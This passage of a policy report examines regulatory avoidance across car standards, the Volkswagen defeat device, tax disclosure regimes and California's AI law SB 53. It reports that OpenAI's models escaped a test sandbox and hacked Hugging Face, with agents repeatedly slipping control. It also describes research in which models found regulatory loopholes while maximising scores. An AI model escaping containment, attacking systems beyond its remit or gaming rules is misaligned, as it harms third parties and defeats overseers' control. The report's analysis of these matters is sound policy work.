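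Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback introduced in 2000, counted as a light truck because of its removable seats. In 2004 Subaru raised the ground clearance of its Outback, a family car, so that it would qualify too. Both companies acted lawfully. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, light trucks rose from about a fifth of new American vehicles in 1975 to more than 60% in the early 2020s. The standards explain only part of this rise, because many buyers preferred larger vehicles, fuel was often cheap, and a 25% tariff protected American truck makers from imports.

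Regulators responded more slowly to car makers than to chip makers. They did not count most small two-wheel-drive sport utility vehicles as cars until the 2011 model year. By then they were also basing each vehicle's target on its "footprint", the area between its wheels. This made it harder for manufacturers to comply by selling smaller vehicles, but it gave them a new reason to build larger ones, because vehicles with larger footprints had easier targets. In July 2025 Congress cut the fines for missing the standards to zero, which removed most of the reason to avoid the standards.

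### Volkswagen's defeat device

American emissions law also sets numerical limits, which manufacturers prove they meet in laboratory tests. A manufacturer could pass those tests with a car that pollutes more on the road, so regulators ban "defeat devices". They define a defeat device by its effect, as any control that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" under conditions reasonably expected in normal driving. A control is exempt in a few cases, such as when the official test substantially includes those conditions or when the control protects the vehicle from damage.

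Volkswagen sold diesel cars with such a device from the 2009 model year. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the software reduced their effectiveness, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

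Engineers at West Virginia University found the software by accident, with no help from the wording of the ban. They were doing a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that wanted to know how clean American diesels were in everyday use. They put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. California's regulators investigated. Volkswagen recalled the cars for a software update, but when the regulators retested them, emissions were still too high. The company admitted using the device in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels.

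This was evasion rather than avoidance, because Volkswagen hid the software from regulators. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges that included obstruction of justice. But if the law had limited only the laboratory results, the software would have been lawful, because the cars passed the tests. The functional ban made the software illegal without anyone having to foresee how it would work. The government had already used the ban in 1998 against seven makers of heavy diesel engines, whose software allowed higher emissions during steady motorway driving. BIS, by contrast, had to write a new limit after the A800 and find another way to restrict the H20.

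Manufacturers can still dispute the exceptions to a functional rule. The European Union has a similar ban, with an exception for devices that protect the engine. Volkswagen's repair software for European cars kept one emission control fully effective only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and the company argued that the limit protected the engine. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exception cannot cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year in normal driving. The judges reasoned that the exception would otherwise apply more often than the ban.

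## What did California do when the Hugging Face attack fell outside its AI law?

BIS rewrote its chip limits because Nvidia had designed products to fall just below them, but nobody had been trying to use the gap that California discovered in its AI law, SB 53, in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had carried it out. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The attorney general has since sued OpenAI under much broader laws.

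### Why OpenAI did not have to report the attack

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the attack did not count because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* does not discuss the attack, but it states that no current model meets the law's threshold of 10^26 operations, which suggests another possible reason.

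The statute lists four types of critical safety incident.

| Type of incident | What else the law requires | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
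| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on the scale of $1 billion, so the first three types don't apply. SB 53 tells courts to interpret it liberally, but even a liberal reading of "bodily injury" would not include stolen credentials.

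Only the fourth type excludes evaluations, and the exclusion is narrower than KQED's account suggests. It applies to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably did not apply. The state would have had more trouble showing that escaping through a software flaw is a "deceptive" technique, and that the escape demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Both points were arguable, so the state could have taken a more aggressive position than it did.

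The compute threshold is the least likely explanation. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so if the models were below that threshold, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack, however much harm they did. But in May OpenAI had published the safety framework that SB 53 requires of large frontier developers, which suggests that it considers itself covered. Brookings' statement is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's estimate that the leading models take about 10^27 operations to train.

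The best official evidence of why the attack fell outside SB 53 is the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September. Newsom asked for advice on updating the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order does not mention compute. Together with the statute, it indicates that the attack was excluded mainly because SB 53 requires physical or catastrophic harm before a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident.

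### A gap in scope

The attack is not evidence of deliberate avoidance. There is no sign that OpenAI designed its test around SB 53's definitions, or that it would have run the test differently under a broader law. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack but never told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. OpenAI then announced the attack, although SB 53 did not require it to. It resembles the biology laboratory that happened to fall below a compute limit more than the company that trimmed its training run.

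A general anti-avoidance rule would not have helped here, because OpenAI had made no arrangement to escape the reporting duty. The legislature needed only a broader definition.

The definition also fits the law's aim poorly. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A near miss can provide that evidence just as well as a fatal accident can, and before anyone dies. Even after a fatal accident, the developer would report to the state, which need not tell the public.

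Now that developers know where the gap is, one could deliberately use it, for example by describing more of its internal work as evaluations designed to elicit deception, so that it would not have to report any deception it found. This would resemble using a research label to escape the EU's AI Act. It is only a possibility, but legislators could prevent it by requiring reports whenever a model's actions affect systems outside the test.

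### People v. OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, although violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the unfair competition law.

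Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while violating its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

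Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An authority that can demand documents can still spend months arguing about which ones it will get.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

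That reply does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people, but it is more relevant to the claim about inadequate safeguards. If no laboratory can reliably contain its most capable models, a judge will find it hard to say which safeguards were "necessary". Bonta could respond that a company that cannot contain a model should not remove the model's protections and test it on a network with a route to the internet.

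### What broad standards can replace

Like anti-avoidance doctrines in tax, the laws Bonta is using can reach some conduct that a more specific rule misses. A judge can find that OpenAI's practices were unfair or endangered the public, even though the attack was not a critical safety incident under SB 53. Bonta also does not have to prove that OpenAI was trying to get around any rule, so these laws can cover accidental gaps that a general anti-avoidance rule would miss.

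The broad laws would do less about the company that stopped training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, because staying under a threshold is not a nuisance in itself. A general anti-avoidance rule could impose the safety duties before the company released the model. Under the broad laws, Bonta would probably have to wait until the company misled someone or put the public at risk before he could ask a court for an order. These laws are therefore better at remedying dangerous conduct than at restoring a duty that a developer has avoided.

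Lawsuits are also slow. SB 53 would have required a report within 15 days if its definition had covered the attack. Bonta took almost four months to file a complaint, and a trial and appeals could take years. By then OpenAI will probably have retired the models involved. A judge could act sooner by granting a temporary order, but only with enough evidence to justify one.

Fair notice is also a problem. OpenAI could argue that the legislature considered which AI incidents matter and chose to leave this kind out, much as Côté argued in *Deans Knight* that Parliament had chosen a narrow test of control. The state has a good answer in SB 53's findings, which say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". The legislature evidently did not think reporting alone would be enough.

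OpenAI also had more notice than most companies would. Bonta points out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had internal policies on how to prevent them. A small developer with no such policies could more fairly complain that nobody had told it what the law required. But if a company's public promises make it easier to sue, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. SB 53 limits this effect by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and forbidding them to make materially misleading statements about their compliance with it.

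Neither side has much precedent to rely on. Florida has also sued OpenAI for public nuisance, over harm to ChatGPT users, and The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls this an unusual legal approach. Florida's case concerns a product that OpenAI sold to the public, so a ruling there might not settle whether an internal test can be a nuisance.

### The framework OpenAI wrote for itself

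OpenAI may have broken SB 53 in a different way. The law requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of failing to do so at least three times.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released between June and September. OpenAI had instead published evaluations under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project says the older policy does not include an assessment of loss of control, the risk that the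 Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

OpenAI told Fortune that it is "confident" in its compliance. It said that its approach is based on the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

On the facts reported, the Midas Project has the better argument. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so explaining other practices in that document is not enough if the company ignores the commitments in it. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but a large developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework and their results. No court has ruled on the allegations. If a court treated each release as a single violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

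A developer can lawfully avoid this problem by promising less from the start. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer can also remove a promise later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This could be much cheaper than changing how it trains a model. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. The finding shows how easily a company can revise its own rules, though it doesn't show that SB 53 caused the changes.

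### Proposals to widen SB 53

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that might get past another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

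This wording would cover the Hugging Face attack and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. However, it joins two conditions with "and", as did the rule that let Nvidia sell the A800. A model that broke into a hospital's network and shut it down without exposing confidential information would meet only one condition, so the definition would not apply. The definition also would not cover an attack on the developer's own systems, which Bonta alleges OpenAI's agents have carried out too. OpenAI separately proposed stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security controls.

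A report that Newsom commissioned goes further. It recommends wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The California State Assembly analysis records that the legislature removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 in 2025 to satisfy opponents.

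The governor's summary of the report does not mention compute thresholds. If legislators broaden the definition of an incident but keep the threshold of 10^26 operations, a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 will still not have to report an incident, even if its model attacks someone. The baseline standards might be harder to avoid, because the summary says that "all AI companies must follow" them. If that is meant literally, the standards would have no size or compute threshold to stay under, but they would also cover the smallest start-ups, which the legislature has so far tried to spare.

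The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the summary describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Legislators should not copy that phrase into a statute, because a developer could have an engineer approve each design and claim that a human had contributed. Yew and colleagues give a similar example, in which a firm adds a human reviewer to escape the EU's definition of an AI system. A cap based on how much of the research AI systems actually do would be harder to avoid, though also harder to measure.

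None of these changes is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). But California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore close the gap in January 2028, about a year and a half after the attack.

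## How can regulators learn of a scheme before it spreads?

California's SB 53 determines what the state learns after something has gone wrong. A regulator that wants to stop avoidance needs to learn of schemes earlier, because it can't defeat one it has never heard of. Suppose it would win 80% of its cases against developers that trim their training runs, but hears about only half of the schemes. Its chance of defeating any one scheme is 40%, as in the earlier calculation of when avoidance is worthwhile. If it heard about 90% of them, the chance would rise to 72% with no change in the rule or the penalty.

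### From audits to early notice

Tax authorities used to find schemes by auditing returns. A return may arrive a year or more after the transaction, and the audit can take several more years. In the meantime, the promoter (the adviser who designed the scheme) can sell it to hundreds of other clients.

In 2000 the US Treasury began requiring taxpayers to report certain transactions separately. The Code of Federal Regulations (2004) set out six categories of these "reportable transactions". Some depended on how an adviser sold the deal, for example in confidence or with a promise to refund the fee if the tax benefit failed. Others depended on the result, such as a large loss. The most serious category was the listed transaction. A transaction falls into this category if it is the same as or "substantially similar" to a scheme that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has publicly identified as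 tax avoidance.

The Treasury later added a category called "transactions of interest". Tax Controversy 360's *Tax consulting firm permitted to challenge final micro-captive reporting regulations* (2025) explains that the IRS presumes a listed transaction is for avoidance but sees only a potential for abuse in a transaction of interest. Reporting either kind does not determine whether the taxpayer owes more tax, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Flaster Greenberg's *Micro Captive Insurance Companies Not Listed Transactions* puts the penalty for failing to report a listed transaction at $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company, compared with $10,000 and $50,000 for other reportable transactions.

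Britain put the main duty to report on promoters. Under the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS), which Parliament created in 2004, a promoter must normally describe a scheme to HMRC within five working days of offering it to clients. HMRC issues a reference number, which every client must put on a tax return. HMRC can therefore read about a scheme before anyone files a return that uses it, and can later count the users. A large company that designs a scheme for itself must report it too.

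A promoter has to disclose a scheme if it is expected to produce a tax advantage as a main benefit and has at least one "hallmark", a feature common in avoidance. A scheme meets one hallmark if a promoter would want to keep it secret from competitors or from HMRC. It meets another if an experienced client would pay a premium fee for it. Because these tests are hypothetical, a promoter can't escape them by leaving the secrecy clause out of the contract or charging a flat fee.

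The European Union adopted a similar system for cross-border arrangements in 2018, in a directive known as DAC6. Advisers have 30 days to report an arrangement with a hallmark, though some hallmarks count only if a tax advantage is one of the main benefits someone could reasonably expect from the arrangement. Member states share the reports through a central database. Such sharing would be useful for AI, since a developer can train a model in one country and serve it from another.

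### A marker that is costly to avoid

The American rules on small insurance companies like Sunil Patel's show how such a marker works. The Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations* describes three tests that the Treasury adopted in January 2025 for insurers that pay tax only on their investment income. An insurer fails the first if its customers, their owners or related parties hold at least 20% of it. It fails the second if it has passed its premium income back to them as untaxed financing, such as a loan. It fails the third if its claims over ten years come to less than 30% of its premiums. An insurer that fails all three is part of a listed transaction. An insurer that fails the first is part of a transaction of interest if it also fails the second or its claims are below 60% of premiums.

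Suppose a dental practice pays $1 million a year for ten years to an insurer that the dentist owns.

| Claims over ten years | Untaxed loan to the dentist | What the dentist must report |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million (5% of premiums) | Yes | Listed transaction |
| $0.5 million (5%) | No | Transaction of interest |
| $4 million (40%) | No | Transaction of interest |
| $6.5 million (65%) | Yes | Transaction of interest |
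| $6.5 million (65%) | No | Nothing |

A marker is harder to avoid if it is part of what makes the scheme profitable. To get from the first row to the last, the dentist has to stop borrowing the premiums and either insure against things that actually happen or charge herself much less. By then she has something close to ordinary insurance and has lost most of the scheme's benefit. The buffer zone in the American chip rules also gave early notice, but Nvidia could design the H20 to fall just below it and still have a chip worth selling.

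The tests also cover some honest insurers. A federal court in Tennessee accepted this in March 2026 because the IRS had explained how each test helps it identify possible avoidance. The court also rejected the argument that the tests added new conditions for the tax benefit, since owners who have to report can still qualify for it.

### Taking the profit out of delay

Learning of a scheme early doesn't stop people from using it while the dispute goes on. Until 2014, the user of a British scheme could usually keep the disputed tax until the case ended. HMRC can now issue an accelerated payment notice to require payment within 90 days if, for example, the scheme had a DOTAS number. Taxpayers can't appeal against the notice, but they get the money back with interest if they win the case.

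Parliament introduced follower notices in the same year. When HMRC wins a final ruling against one taxpayer, it can tell others who used a similar scheme to give up the tax advantage or risk a penalty, originally up to 50% of the tax in dispute and now normally up to 30%. Rangers Football Club, for example, had paid money into trusts, which then lent it to players. In 2017, the UK Supreme Court held that this money was taxable pay, and HMRC could rely on that ruling against other employers without arguing the same point hundreds of times.

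Other penalties apply to the people who sell the schemes. Since 2017, anyone who enabled an abusive scheme that HMRC later defeats can owe a penalty equal to the fee they earned from it. In the United States, an adviser who fails to report a listed transaction can lose at least half of the income from it. These penalties would be less useful against AI developers, because they have their own engineers and learn techniques such as distillation from published papers, so there may be no promoter to punish.

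A taxpayer who applies for an advance ruling describes a plan to the tax authority and learns how the authority will treat it before carrying it out. The IRS publishes its rulings with the names removed. A similar system for AI would help the honest developer in the earlier example, who faced an expected cost of $600,000 from the risk of an investigation or a wrong decision. A regulator would also learn from the applications which designs companies were considering, although a company planning to avoid the law would have little reason to apply.

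An AI regulator could copy accelerated payment by requiring developers to run the safety tests while they dispute whether the law covers their models. Unlike tax, the cost of testing and the months of delay can't be refunded if the developer turns out to be right, so this power would need a quick appeal.

### Two setbacks

The IRS could add schemes to its list quickly because it published notices without first asking for comments. In 2016 it published a notice on small insurers, and CIC Services, a Tennessee firm that helps businesses set them up, sued. The IRS relied on a statute that bars lawsuits intended to stop tax collection. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court’s Decision in CIC Services, LLC v. Internal Revenue Service* (2021) reports that the justices unanimously narrowed that protection. They decided only that the lawsuit could proceed. A district judge struck down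 the notice in 2022 because the IRS had skipped the comment period and gathered too little evidence.

In *Mann Construction*, decided the same month, a federal appeals court set aside a 2007 listing notice for the same procedural failure, according to KPMG's *Sixth Circuit* (2022). Caplin & Drysdale's *Obtaining Refunds of Section 6707A and Section 6707 Penalties* counted 36 notices on listed transactions and 6 on transactions of interest that the ruling called into question.

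The IRS then wrote a full regulation on small insurers, which it finished in January 2025 after considering more than 100 comments. The Tennessee court upheld it in March 2026. Six weeks later, a Texas court struck down the half on listed transactions but kept the half on transactions of interest. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Listed Transaction Rule for Micro-Captive Insurance Arrangements* (2026) explains that the IRS had not shown that most transactions meeting its tests avoided tax, so it could not presume that they did. *Federal Court Upholds IRS Micro-Captive Transactions of Interest Rule* (2026) reports that another Texas court has since upheld the rule on transactions of interest. Both sides in the first Texas case have appealed, according to Mealey's *IRS Cross-Appeals Ruling That Vacated Microcaptive Listed Transaction Rule* (2026). Ten years after the original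 notice, it is still unclear whether the IRS can list these transactions.

All three courts upheld the demand for information, but only one upheld the presumption of avoidance. An AI statute should therefore let the regulator require reports without accusing anyone of avoidance. It should also state expressly how fast the regulator can add a new marker, since the IRS lost years by assuming it could do so quickly.

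Britain suffered a setback because it acted too late on what it knew. From the late 1990s, many contractors and employees received part of their pay as trust loans that nobody expected them to repay. HMRC knew about many of these schemes, some of them through DOTAS, but often failed to open an enquiry in time. In 2017 Parliament imposed the "loan charge", which treated all such loans made since April 1999 and still unpaid in April 2019 as income from a single year. A contractor who had borrowed £15,000 a year for ten years would have had £150,000 added to one year's income, much of it taxed at 40% or more.

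MPs linked several suicides to the charge. Amyas Morse, a former head of the National Audit Office, reviewed it in 2019 and recommended excluding loans made before 9 December 2010. He also recommended excluding loans made from then until April 2016 if the taxpayer had reasonably disclosed the scheme and HMRC had done nothing. The government accepted both changes. The tax adviser Ray McCann later carried out a second review, after which the government offered easier settlements in November 2025.

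Morse's second exclusion is more relevant to AI. If a developer reports a design and the regulator stays silent for years, the developer can fairly object when the regulator later treats that design as abuse. A disclosure law could give the regulator a deadline to reply, as the chip rules gave BIS 25 days to object.

### What AI regulators can see

In Europe, providers notify the Commission when they cross 10^25 training operations or learn that they will. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report plans for training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The state laws require incident reports, and Illinois will add independent audits for large frontier developers in 2028.

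These duties apply only to developers the law already covers. The company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to notify anyone or report incidents in California, or admit an auditor in Illinois. A tax authority would learn about a comparable plan because disclosure depends on the plan's features, not on whether it succeeds.

An employee could tell the regulator, but SB 53's whistleblower protection is also limited. It covers staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who revealed that the company had cut its training run to avoid the act would be reporting lawful conduct by a firm the act doesn't cover. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers avoidance as well as unlawful acts, because its definition of a breach includes acts that "defeat the object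 or the purpose" of the rules. The directive has applied to reports of AI Act infringements since August 2026, and an engineer could argue that the broader definition applies to those reports too.

A hallmark for AI could apply to any developer that uses more than half of the limit and trains on many of another model's answers. Many developers would have to report for ordinary reasons, so the form would have to be short and carry no presumption of avoidance. The regulator would still have learned of the company's trillion tokens of distillation before the model's release.

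### Logging how companies use their chips

A more ambitious proposal would give auditors a continuous record of how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any restriction on AI development needs such a record, because otherwise a company could do the restricted work on computers that nobody monitors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it might work. They want companies to slow down by moving chips from research to serving customers and safety work, so they need a way to check how the chips are used.

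Each company would log every job its chips perform. For a research job, the log would record its owner, the type of chip it used and for how long, its code and data, and links to any other jobs it started. For a model answering customers, the log would record the customer's access key, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the conversation.

The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as not improving capabilities. It would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. In the example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. An outside auditor would verify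 the disclosure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* suggests putting it in the company's SB 53 framework at first, then moving it somewhere with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that further auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure. They reached this estimate by reasoning about the design, which no company has tried. They write in their blog version that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

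An error of 6% might be acceptable for checking that research has fallen from 64% of a company's compute to 20%, but it would be too large to show which side of a threshold the company in the running example was on. If the same error applied to a training total, 9.9 × 10^25 operations could really be 1.05 × 10^26. The details in the log would be more useful than the total because they would show that the company had trained on another model's answers. The log of the firm that sold those answers would show one customer buying a trillion tokens. Neither log would show why the company did this, but they would give a regulator specific questions to ask.

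### Models that search for loopholes

Disclosure regimes assume that someone has to think of a scheme and that clever advisers are expensive. Language models are making both assumptions less true. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would find loopholes if it was rewarded only for doing well under a set of rules. They built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reproduce real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed a known loophole, 20 are synthetic systems with a planted loophole, and 20 move those synthetic systems into fictional worlds.

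The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan in ordinary language, with no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, converted the plan into actions, worked out the consequences and scored the plan. A plan earned nothing if it violated a current rule. Otherwise it earned more for ranking above the other plans in its group and for beating the best score so far. After each successful exploit, the simulation added a new rule to close that loophole, and training continued.

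In the 32 historical systems, the trained model found 61.25% of the loopholes that the authorities had later closed. One plan for buying cheap airline tickets matched nine of the ten amendments in its system. In a simulation of American drug-patent law, the model's early exploits matched abuses that Congress had dealt with in 2003 and the Supreme Court in 2013. Its later exploits matched practices that bills still before Congress would ban.

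Training contributed less to this than the headline figure suggests. The untrained model found 53.75% when Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of plans from it. In the fictional worlds, it outperformed the model trained there, 60.6% to 52.1%. The historical loopholes came from news reports, forums and policy documents, so the model may already have read about some of them. The fictional results are better evidence that it can find gaps it has not seen described, though the fictional gaps were planted to be discoverable.

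The results after the repairs are more worrying for drafters. When training continued for 100 rounds in five of the systems, the scores levelled off early but new loopholes kept accumulating. Many later plans used the same trick as before, reworded to comply with the new rule, because the repairs had targeted a visible feature of the exploit rather than its mechanism. Canada's Parliament had a similar experience with tax advisers before 1988. Increasing the penalties in the scoring system up to twentyfold delayed the first exploit but barely reduced the share of loopholes found. Liu and colleagues did not test a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), which would prohibit defeating a regulation's purpose, so the experiment shows that repeated patching is weak but not that a GAAR would do better.

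The usual safeguards did little. Models often refused direct requests for loopholes but almost never refused when asked to maximise a score. The trained model recognised only 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative.

### Testing a law before it passes

Legislators could run a similar search on a draft bill. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) proposed this for tax legislation in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*. They built a test, Shelter Check, from 36 known American schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's list of abusive transactions. They gave two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5, the relevant law, a taxpayer's situation and a goal, and asked for a complete scheme. A tax lawyer judged that 18 of the 72 answers would work.

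One of the 18 was apparently new, as the researchers searched for an earlier description and found none. The taxpayer joins an investment fund that makes two opposite bets, so that one loses what the other gains. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other investors then add money, so most of the later gain goes to them.

The models were worse at recognising schemes that would fail. When the researchers altered each of the 36 schemes so that it clearly could not work, the three newer models they tested still rated between 12 and 20 of them legally arguable. A drafter would have to pay experts to sort real gaps from these false alarms. Experts spent at least nine hours writing up and checking each known scheme, and many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but today's are much stronger.

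Another approach is to translate the law into formal rules and have software agents search them for profitable combinations. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) exposed a loophole this way. They think that, with enough computing power, anyone could test every new law. Their main obstacle was translating the law, which language models did not do well enough.

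Drafters have some advantages over people trying to avoid the rules. They can search for schemes before the law exists, fix the gaps they find in private and choose wording that is easier to defend. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 schemes with IRS researchers but published only five, so that taxpayers could not copy the rest. A regulator could also repeat the search whenever a stronger model appeared.

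Developers can search for gaps in a law after its text is final, using newer models and private knowledge of their own plans, and they need only one that works. A legislature that finds the same gap still has to pass an amendment to close it. In AI law, the regulated companies also build the best tools for this search. Unless legislators adopt new drafting habits, the companies will probably gain more from these tools than legislators do.

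Even a small cut in restructuring costs might make avoidance profitable again. In the earlier example, with an anti-avoidance clause, a developer expected to save $18 million by avoiding the law at a cost of $19 million, including $6 million for restructuring. If AI cut the restructuring cost to $4 million, the total would fall to $17 million, less than the expected saving. To deter the developer, the regulator would then need more than a 42.5% chance of defeating the scheme, up from 37.5%. Cheaper legal ideas would not reduce the $9 million in lost capability, though. Engineering tricks for keeping a model under a compute limit are already well known, so AI is likely to weaken compute limits less than definitions, exemptions and reporting rules, where a company can change its position by changing its paperwork.

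## Did anti-avoidance measures reduce avoidance?

General anti-avoidance rules have probably reduced corporate tax avoidance, mainly among the companies that avoided the most tax. The evidence for disclosure rules is weaker, and the AI laws are too new to have much of a record. The main difficulty is that researchers can count only the avoidance they can see. If a tax authority finds 600 schemes one year and 300 five years later, its measures may have deterred half of them. But promoters may also be selling as many schemes as before and hiding them better, or their clients may have switched to a method the authority doesn't count.

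### What Britain loses to avoidance

Each year HMRC estimates the tax gap, the difference between the tax due and the tax it collects, and attributes part of it to avoidance. According to HMRC's *Clamping down on promoters of tax avoidance* (2021), new measures helped to cut the avoidance part from £3.7 billion in 2005–06 to £1.7 billion in 2018–19. HMRC's *Promoters of tax avoidance* gives the same fall as a share of all tax due, from 0.9% to 0.3%. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) estimates the avoidance part at £0.7 billion for 2023–24.

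These figures do not form a single series. In 2012 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported HMRC's estimate of avoidance for 2010–11 as £5 billion, well above the figure HMRC later gave for 2005–06. HMRC has since changed its methods more than once. Its 2025 revision lowered avoidance's share of the tax gap, and estimates using the new method for personal taxes go back only to 2015–16. HMRC calls its breakdown of the tax gap by behaviour illustrative because it relies partly on assumptions and expert judgement. It has described its method for marketed schemes, which promoters sell to many clients, as experimental.

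The estimates also leave out a large part of the subject. TaxWatch's *The Tax Gap* points out that HMRC does not count profits that multinationals shift to other countries. If a company replaced a domestic scheme with profit shifting, the avoidance figure would fall even though the company paid no more tax.

Even an accurate series would not show which measure had worked. Parliament introduced disclosure in 2004, the GAAR in 2013 and accelerated payments in 2014. All three applied across the country, so there is no unaffected group to compare with. The fall from £3.7 billion to £1.7 billion is large enough that some of it is probably real, but there is no basis for attributing it to the GAAR alone.

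### Why promoters stopped disclosing schemes

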